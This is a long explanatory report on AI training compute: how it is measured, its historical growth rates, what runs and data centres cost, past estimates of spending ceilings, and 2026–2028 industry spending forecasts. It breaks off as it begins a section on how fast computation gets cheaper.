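# How AI training compute would grow after spending levels off, and how long it would take to reach brain-scale amounts

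## Training compute and what makes it grow

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence model. Developers keep increasing it because larger models trained on more data with more computation have reliably been more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit that tracks AI development, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth came from developers paying for more chips and running them for longer, since the amount of computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year.

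Spending on a single model cannot outgrow the world economy indefinitely. Once it stops outgrowing the economy, which forecasters might call a spending plateau, training compute would grow roughly as fast as computation gets cheaper. A thousandfold increase takes a little over four years if compute grows fivefold a year, and about twenty years if it grows 1.4-fold a year. This difference matters a good deal to people who forecast AI by comparing training runs with biology. Several authors have estimated how much computation takes place in a human brain, during a childhood, or over the whole evolution of nervous systems, and asked when a training run might match it. Estimating that date requires a starting amount of compute, a growth rate and a price.

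### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form much like scientific notation. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and that its successor GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, or about 9,000 times as much.

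FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Many texts write "FLOPS" for both, so readers often have to infer the meaning from context. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-4's training comes to about 243,000 of them.

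OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which first drew wide attention to the growth of training compute, used that unit and set conventions that later researchers largely kept. OpenAI counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, whatever the numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, though it needs far less circuitry. Researchers also count only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) gives the practical reason that developers generally do not report earlier experiments and failed attempts.

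Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the training compute of a model from a simple identity:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Speed here means the maximum rate at which the chip can work, and utilisation is the fraction of that maximum which the chip achieves in practice. It is always below one, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. OpenAI's worked example was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a maximum of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation, which gives

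2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 × (5.5 × 86,400) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI also counted the operations directly, from the network's structure and the number of images it processed, and the result was within 10% of that figure. The two methods often agreed closely when OpenAI could use both. Still, it warned that an estimate based on the number of chips and days of training can easily be off by a factor of two, and it aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

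The same identity can be applied to a current model. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days. iXBT's *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that Nvidia, in a demonstration with 12,288 of its GB300 chips, sustained 1,060 teraflop/s (1.06 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) per chip while training a large language model. This is an achieved speed, so it already includes utilisation. If Astra's chips worked at the same rate, the run used between 8 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They may have run slower, because a manufacturer's demonstration probably shows its chip at its best and OpenAI may have used a slower chip.

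### The cost of a run and the price of a system

The identity also has a money form:

training compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

A chip that sustains 1,060 teraflop/s performs about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Infobae assumes that a chip-hour costs $2.50 to $3.50. At that price, a dollar buys between 1.1 and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the whole Astra run costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

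This is the cost of the run, which is much smaller than the price of the training system (the chips, networking, buildings and power supply) because a run takes up only a small part of the system's useful life. If that life is four years, a hundred-day run uses about 7% of it, so the run costs about 7% of the purchase price, plus electricity and upkeep.

Epoch AI calculated the cost of training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, in both ways. It estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $490 million at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. For the second calculation, Epoch spread the chips' purchase price over the period in which they lose their value, counted the share for the months the run used them, and added the power bill. The result was again $490 million.

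Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the data centre of that name in Memphis had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026, about 73 times the cost of the Grok 4 run, and held the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. If a developer could use every chip there to train one model, the Grok 4 run's 246 million chip-hours would take about nine days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the largest data centre of December 2025 could have trained GPT-4 more than twenty times in a month.

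A forecast that caps spending at, say, $100 billion means very different things depending on whether the money buys a system or pays for a run. The two amounts have also grown at different rates. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, which Human Progress quotes, found that the hardware cost of the leading systems doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. The cost of the largest runs rose faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year, according to a 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Longer runs would explain at least part of the difference, because the longer a run occupies a system, the more of the system's price counts toward the cost of the run.

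### Compound growth and tenfold time

The amounts in this subject range over so many orders of magnitude that it helps to ask how long a quantity takes to grow by a factor of ten. If it multiplies by g every year, then after t years it has multiplied by g to the power t. Setting that equal to ten and taking logarithms gives

tenfold time = ln 10 / ln g

The tenfold time is also 3.32 times the doubling time, which is the form in which most researchers publish their results.

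| Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5× | 3.4 months | 0.9 years |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
| 3.55× | 6.6 months | 1.8 years |
| 1.55× | 19 months | 5.3 years |
| 1.4× | 25 months | 6.8 years |
| 1.2× | 46 months | 12.6 years |

At a constant growth rate, each factor of ten takes the same time, so a millionfold gap takes six times as long to close as a tenfold one, or about 41 years at 1.4 times a year. Small errors in the growth rate matter far more when growth is slow. Dropping from 5 times a year to 4 adds about three months to the time each factor of ten takes, while dropping from 1.4 to 1.2 adds almost six years.

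### Seventy years of measurements

For most of the history of AI, training compute grew about as fast as computers improved. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) examined 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until 2010, which is growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year. That is close to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The estimate is uncertain because only 19 of the systems date from that period, but OpenAI had found a similar doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012. These decades are the closest historical example of compute growth without fast-rising budgets.

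Training compute began to grow faster around 2010 to 2012, as researchers took up deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and began to run it on GPUs. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of 15 systems found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, increasing more than 300,000-fold in total. The original version, which AI Impacts quotes, gave 3.5 months. At either rate, compute grew about elevenfold a year.

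That pace ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added more recent systems to the chart and found that training compute had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program near the top of OpenAI's chart.

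Much of the disagreement is due to two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. DeepMind spent most of their training compute on simulated games that generated training data, and the total was far above that of any other system of the time. As a result, a trend line that ends with these programs looks very steep, while one that starts with them looks almost flat. Using a larger dataset, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also fitted a separate, slower trend, with a doubling time of about ten months, to the very large models that corporations had trained since late 2015, though they chose those models partly by judgement and said the data could be read in other ways.

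When Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as much data, it dropped the separate trend and looked at every model that was among the ten largest when released. Compute for these models had grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010. Growth was slower after about 2018, at a factor of 4.2 a year without the two AlphaGo programs and 3.3 with them. Epoch tentatively suggested that developers had at first been catching up with existing hardware, and that runs above about 10²² FLOP then required large, purpose-built clusters. Epoch also checked such rates against later models. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, growth by a factor of four a year gives 10²⁵ for March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023. Epoch estimated that the largest models of those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵.

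According to Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026, AI training compute has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval for the annual factor is four to six.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into the factors of the compute identity. Each year, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the factors multiply, the number of chips accounts for about two fifths of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the remaining quarter. Utilisation may also have improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch left it out because it had figures for only 22 models. The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch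 measured for training compute directly, because the database lacks different details for different models.

The money form divides the same growth into spending and FLOP per dollar. Extra chips and extra days of training both cost money, so both count as spending. On the November 2026 dashboard, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and training compute by a factor of five, so FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4. Spending then accounts for a little under four fifths of the growth in compute. With Epoch's older figures, 2.4 a year for cost and about 4.2 for compute, its share is nearer three fifths. If spending had stayed level while hardware improved just as fast, compute would have grown by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.7 a year. The lower figure is based on newer data and is close to what other evidence on the price of computation suggests.

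Run length will probably be the first factor to stop adding to compute growth. It has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach an economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. Budgets show no sign yet of levelling off. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Those totals cover everything a company does with its chips, so they indicate how much it could afford to spend on one model, not how much it has spent on one.

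### The largest known run

A 2026 version of Epoch's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a newer, higher estimate for GPT-6 Astra of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, more than fifty million times the compute of OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026) takes the same number from a *New York Times* feature of 15 October 2026. The estimate agrees with the calculation from chips and days above, but this is weak confirmation because both may rely on the same few public statements about the hardware.

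Neither figure comes from a developer's own accounts. Large companies seldom disclose training compute, as Internazionale points out. Epoch AI says its numbers for Grok 4 rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". For some other models, Epoch had even less information and inferred the compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knew. These inferred estimates can't be used to test whether compute drives performance, because they are based on the assumption that it does. Models whose compute nobody can reasonably guess have no estimate, so the true record could be higher than either figure.

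Taken at face value, these estimates also imply that the record for training compute has grown more slowly than the headline rate of five times a year. From GPT-3 to Astra, it rose a little over three thousandfold in just over six years, or about 3.6 times a year. From Grok 4 to Astra, it roughly doubled in fourteen months, whereas fivefold annual growth would have raised it more than sixfold. Epoch fits its trend to the five largest models at each date, so one record that is only modestly larger than the last does not contradict the trend, and a larger unreported run would remove the discrepancy. But it would be unwise to assume that compute kept growing fivefold a year through 2026.

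A sensible starting point for a projection is between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. That factor of two shifts every later date by about five months if training compute grows fivefold a year, or by two years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

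## What a spending plateau is, and where the ceiling has been put

Strictly, a spending plateau means that AI spending grows no faster than the economy. Developers might spend the same amount every year, adjusted for inflation, or a fixed share of GDP, in which case the amount grows with the economy. Forecasters who say that spending will level off may mean either of these, but they may also mean that it will keep outgrowing the economy, but more slowly than before, or that it will collapse because investors lose confidence. News reports often use "plateau" for slower growth too.

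The choice affects how fast compute grows. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, the results are:

| Path of spending | Growth of compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, after inflation | 1.40× | 6.8 years |
| Constant share of GDP, economy growing 3% a year | 1.44× | 6.3 years |
| Growth of 20% a year | 1.68× | 4.4 years |
| Falls by half once, then constant | 1.40× after the fall | 8.9 years |

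Training compute would grow tenfold only half a year sooner if spending held at a constant share of GDP than if it stayed flat. Spending growth of 20% a year would feel like a hard stop to an industry used to 80%, but it would bring each tenfold increase more than two years sooner than flat spending. A crash that halves spending would delay reaching a given amount of compute by about two years, provided spending then stays at the lower level.

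### Flat purchases and a growing stock

Company accounts record purchases of new equipment, but a developer can also train on chips it bought in earlier years. If its purchases stop growing, its stock of installed chips keeps growing until it retires old chips as fast as it buys new ones.

In a hypothetical example, a developer doubles its chip spending every year until it reaches $10 billion a year, then keeps it there. Each chip lasts four years, and each year's chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar as the previous year's.

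| Year | Purchases | Stock at purchase price | Compute of the stock (year 0 = 1) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10bn | $18.75bn | 1.0 | 2.8× |
| 1 | $10bn | $27.5bn | 1.9 | 1.9× |
| 2 | $10bn | $35bn | 3.1 | 1.6× |
| 3 | $10bn | $40bn | 4.6 | 1.5× |
| 4 | $10bn | $40bn | 6.5 | 1.4× |

In year 1 the developer adds $10 billion of chips and retires only the $1.25 billion it bought four years earlier. In year 4 it retires as much as it buys, and from then on compute grows only as fast as hardware improves. By year 4 its compute has grown 6.5-fold since purchases levelled off, compared with the 3.8-fold that hardware improvement alone would have given. If chips lasted longer, the extra growth would continue for longer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as giving its servers and networking equipment useful lives of six years.

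### Carey's ceilings

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) was an early attempt to work out when money would run short. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. Carey wanted to know how long that growth could last and which brain-based amounts of compute it would pass before it ended. The calculation needs a starting cost, a ceiling on cost and the rate at which cost grows.

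Carey used AlphaGo Zero for the starting cost, which he put at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He had little evidence for this figure. DeepMind's chief executive had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. The final run would also have cost $35 million at public cloud prices, and Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of that.

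He set one ceiling for companies and another for the US government. Amazon and Google each had research and development budgets of roughly $20 billion a year, so he took that as the most a company could spend on one experiment. For the government, he set the ceiling at 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. The precedents were the Manhattan Project, whose three-year cost came to nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945, and NASA, whose budget peaked at about 0.55% of GDP in 1966.

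Cost grows more slowly than compute because computation gets cheaper. Carey assumed that its price falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest experiment grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His notes contain a slip here. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute takes 0.97 years to grow tenfold, so each year it grows by 1/0.97, or 1.03, factors of ten. Carey entered 0.97 where the formula needs 1.03. The correct calculation is

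1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 factors of ten a year, or one every 1.05 years

1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 factors of ten a year, or one every 1.28 years

A company's ceiling is 2,000 times the starting cost, or 3.3 orders of magnitude above it, and the government's is about 20,000 times, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Carey also considered new hardware that would make computation a thousand times cheaper on top of the usual improvement, which would add another three orders of magnitude.

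| | Carey's notes | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time for cost to grow tenfold | 1.13–1.39 years | 1.05–1.28 years |
| Company reaches $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| US government reaches $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| Government, with thousandfold cheaper hardware | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

Spending would therefore reach the two ceilings three to six months sooner. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. The upper end should be about 9.3 years, but the lower end doesn't change because he had already rounded 3.7 down to 3.5. His guess about the starting cost matters more than this slip. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million, every date would be six to eight months later.

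Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey called this bold, because by then companies would have dropped out and the government could sustain the trend for about another year. With the corrected figures, that year shrinks to six months at most.

If the trend had continued from July 2018, a company would have spent $20 billion on a training run during 2022, and the government $200 billion by early 2024. No known run has come near either amount, and even training GPT-6 Astra probably cost no more than $1 billion. The trend stopped well before spending reached these limits, as Carey had said it might when he presented his dates as upper bounds.

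But Carey's ceilings were too low as a guide to what companies would pay for AI hardware. The Colossus 2 data centre alone has already cost more than his limit for a company. Amazon expects capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) of about $220 billion in 2026 (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). That is more than his limit for the US government, although Amazon spreads the money over many data centres and uses.

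### One model for the whole of US GDP

In *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, Lohn and Musser (2022) ran a similar calculation for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They priced computation at the advertised rate for Google's chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed. They calculated that, on OpenAI's trend line, which doubles every 3.4 months, training the largest model at the end of 2021 would have taken just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

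From there the cost climbs past one large scientific project after another. It equals the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022, and the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. It passes a year of the Apollo programme in October 2024. In June 2026 a single model costs as much as the entire US economy produces in a year. (Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP, or $450 billion, which is four times the share that Carey's NASA figures give. With his share, the cost would pass Apollo about seven months earlier.)

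Cheaper hardware delays the date only slightly. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every four years, the date moves to November 2026, and if it doubles every two years, to May 2027. Compute on this trend doubles three and a half times a year, so these price declines offset very little of the growth. Chip supply implied a similar deadline. Lohn and Musser estimated that by December 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years, and that having ten times as many chips would delay this by only one year.

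They did not expect anyone to spend that much, but wanted to show that the trend had to break within two or three years. They noted that it might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date. June 2026 has now passed. At CSET's prices, a model costing all of US GDP would have used roughly 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about five thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

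Lohn and Musser's projection failed because they started from the trend line instead of from actual models. The line reached a million petaflop/s-days in late 2021, four times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out more than a year later, and the gap widened with every further doubling. Starting from GPT-3 gives a much better answer. Lohn and Musser estimated that it cost $1.65 million on conservative assumptions and $4.6 million on more realistic ones. If that cost grows 2.4-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's older estimate of the growth rate for the largest runs, it reaches $320 million to $880 million by mid-2026, about what Astra seems to have cost.

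The argument that the trend must break was sound, but it showed very little about what would come next. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to rely far more on better algorithms and hardware than on large increases in compute. Compute instead kept growing four- or fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months, which was slow enough that their objection did not apply. They were right that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly. They also estimated that training a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, but training the real GPT-4 used only a little over half that much compute.

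### Longer lead times

Spending might slow well before it reaches any ceiling, because large projects take longer than small ones. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025. It defines lead time as the time between planning a new model and deploying it, and estimates how it grows with the amount a developer invests in compute:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
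| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion. The amount grows tenfold four times over that range, so each tenfold increase adds about a year.

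The other half of the argument is that investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. So they fund a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting product can earn, and then decide whether to fund the next one, with each wait longer than the last.

Epoch applied this to OpenAI, which it thought had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch's estimate was 2035. The delay depends heavily on how the waits are added up. A trillion dollars is 1.8 factors of ten more than $15 billion, so adding one year per factor of ten would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch gets a longer delay because it lets the waits accumulate from one step to the next. It is also unsure about the basic rate, since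 elsewhere in the same essay its central figure is eight months per factor of ten and it calls four months plausible.

There are ways to reduce the delay. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could speed up the process. Investors might also learn to judge a model's earning power before its release. The argument also concerns a developer's total compute, and training runs can grow faster than that total if they use a larger share of it. Epoch thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years this way.

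Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's later growth rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending are both higher than the 2.2-fold a year in the 2025 essay. But companies do have to wait for capacity. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Anthropic credits its recent revenue partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

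### World GDP by 2040

The most recent calculation of this kind is MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It finds that spending on training a frontier model would exceed world GDP by 2040 if it kept growing at its present pace. The essay does not give the growth rate, but it is possible to see roughly what the claim requires. World GDP is about $129 trillion on MIT FutureTech's figures. If the largest run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026, it reaches various levels after the following times:

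| Cost of one run | Cost grows 2.4× a year | Cost grows 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Carey's company) | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| $200 billion (Carey's government) | 6.1 years | 4.2 years |
| $129 trillion (world GDP) | 13.4 years | 9.4 years |

Growth of 2.4-fold a year gives 2040, and Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5-fold a year gives 2036. Carey's ceilings should have stopped growth by early 2024, but spending would now reach them between 2029 and 2033. It would reach them sooner if they limited the price of the training system instead of the cost of a training run.

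MIT FutureTech describes three ways the current growth in spending could end. In the first, AI that transforms the economy may be only a few factors of ten away, so developers could reach it with one last increase in spending, and the economy would then grow much faster. In the second, such AI is further off and investment has to slow to the pace of its returns, though revenue might still keep investment growing faster than hardware improves. In the third, which is the only plateau in the strict sense, larger models might stop paying for themselves, leaving developers to wait decades for cheaper hardware.

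### What companies spend now

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. The *Financial Times* found nearly the same growth, from $113 billion to $207 billion, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* (2026). The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year. Fitzgerald notes that their third-quarter spending equaled 84% of their total for 2024, so under the 2026 plans annual spending will have almost tripled in two years, growing about 1.7-fold a year.

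Their suppliers have grown even faster. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to late October, up 110% from a year earlier. It expects total revenue to grow 75% in its next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). To meet that demand, it has committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, $203 billion of it in that fiscal year.

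The best figures for developers come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that about two thirds of the first-half spending went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

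These totals are far larger than the cost of any single run. The highest estimate for Astra, $1 billion, is about 0.14% of what the four large companies will spend on capital projects this year. The largest run could therefore keep growing after industry spending levels off, if a developer devoted more of its chips to one model. Vladimir Nesov's projection for a later plateau, for example, assumes a single training system worth $140 billion.

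Spending also grows faster than compute when prices rise. Gartner, a market research firm, expects AI server spending to grow partly because of higher memory prices, and Nvidia plans to change its prices to recover higher supply costs.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

All the large forecasts show spending rising again in 2027, but by different amounts. Gartner forecasts worldwide spending of nearly $957 billion on AI servers that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026). The research firm TrendForce has raised its forecast for spending growth at nine large cloud companies from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (2026).

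The clearest forecast of a plateau comes from the bank JPMorgan, whose strategists expect AI capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off (Bloomberg, *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*, 2026). They think that in late 2027 or early 2028 there will be a quarter when companies expect to spend about the same amount in the following quarter. China National Radio (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 12% growth in 2028 and a calculation by the consultancy Capital Economics in which AI investment falls by about 10% that year.

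| Forecaster | Spending counted | 2027 | 2028 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | AI servers worldwide | up 81% | |
| TrendForce | Capital spending, nine cloud companies | up 60%, to over $1.5tn | |
| Goldman Sachs | AI capital spending, largest cloud companies | up 50%, to $1.2tn | |
| Entext | Same | up about 25% | |
| JPMorgan | All AI capital spending | nearly doubles, to $1.4tn | levels off |
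| Morgan Stanley | Capital spending, cloud companies | | up 12% in 2028 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | down about 10% in 2028 |

Headlines about a peak or a plateau don't distinguish between these cases. JPMorgan seems to mean constant spending. It expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on new data centres from 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. That is the same as its figure for 2027, though the two may not cover quite the same items. Morgan Stanley's 12% growth would still outpace the economy. The consensus forecast in Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* would too, with spending by the largest cloud companies doubling from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030, or 19% a year. This is close to the third path in the earlier table, in which spending grows more slowly but compute still rises by about two thirds each year.

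According to finanzen.net's *Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects the annual increase in AI investment, measured relative to GDP, to peak in early 2027, while spending itself keeps rising. The bank expects US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion, nearly 4% of GDP, by the end of 2027. Carey's 1% was for a single experiment, but an industry at 4% of GDP has much less room to outgrow the economy than one at 1%.

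### Whether revenue can carry it

The case for continued growth is that revenue from customers is rising faster than spending on compute. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute bill rose less than fourfold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Serving customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half, and revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also has $131 billion in reserve, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

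The cloud companies report similar demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, Microsoft's grew 48%, and Amazon's chief executive thinks his company's can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic all say that demand exceeds what they can supply. If so, the supply of chips and buildings limits spending now, and spending should rise as suppliers expand.

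However, the largest buyers have nearly used up the cash their businesses generate. Over the past year the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than the year before. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than their businesses generated, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over. They can borrow, but JPMorgan's strategists think that the debt markets are close to their limit and that AI will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, largely from these same companies' cash flow. Shareholders have begun to object. The companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their October results, more than half of it at Alphabet, Google's parent, although weak growth in its search business was partly responsible.

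Developers have also promised to pay for capacity years ahead. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments are fixed. Estimates of those commitments depend on what is counted. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) contrasts a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade with a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion in potential spending. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the Reuters figure whether or not it uses the capacity.

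Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing. If revenue stayed at that level, it would fall well short of the cost of those deals, but two more quarters of 45% growth would bring it to about $140 billion a year, comfortably more than they cost.

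Gartner warned in October that revenue from companies and consumers would not be enough to make all the AI industry's planned investment profitable, and that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030. Some of today's demand also depends on financing from suppliers. Nvidia has given guarantees of up to $118 billion, most of it for an Ohio data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI. Such support keeps sales up while confidence lasts, but would spread the losses if confidence failed.

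The revenue figures make it unlikely that spending will level off in 2027, but they are weaker evidence about later years. Anthropic's sales grew from a very small base, and a business can comfortably cover its current costs while ordering far more capacity than its customers will ever pay for. Much of the 2027 spending is also already under contract, so a loss of confidence next year would mainly reduce spending in 2028 and later.

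### No plateau by December 2026

Spending figures up to December 2026 show no sign of a plateau. Capital spending is growing by more than 80% a year, and Anthropic's compute spending is growing much faster. The four large cloud companies say they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald expects their total to reach about a trillion dollars. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion this year to $278 billion next year. The largest known training run has grown more slowly, but probably not for lack of money, because its cost is very small compared with these budgets.

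The few hints of a slowdown concern 2028. The Chinese company Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and its rival Tencent has begun to consider how efficiently it will spend on AI that year. These signs are early and minor, and they come from companies that spend much less than the American ones. Some forecasts agree with them but don't confirm them. Still, 2028 is the earliest date with any real support. If purchases stayed flat from then on and chips lasted four years, total installed computing power would grow faster than hardware improves until about 2031.

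## How fast computation has become cheaper

Once a developer retires chips as fast as it buys them, its computing power grows only as fast as computation gets cheaper. Published estimates of that rate range from a factor of about 1.15 to 1.8 per year. They differ partly because researchers studied different periods, and partly because they measured computation differently and used different prices.

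### Defining price-performance

Price-performance is the amount of computation one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Researchers usually calculate it from a chip's purchase price. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the number of operations a GPU can perform each second by its launch price, which gives FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplying this by utilisation and by the chip's working life in seconds gives FLOP per dollar, the quantity needed to forecast training compute.

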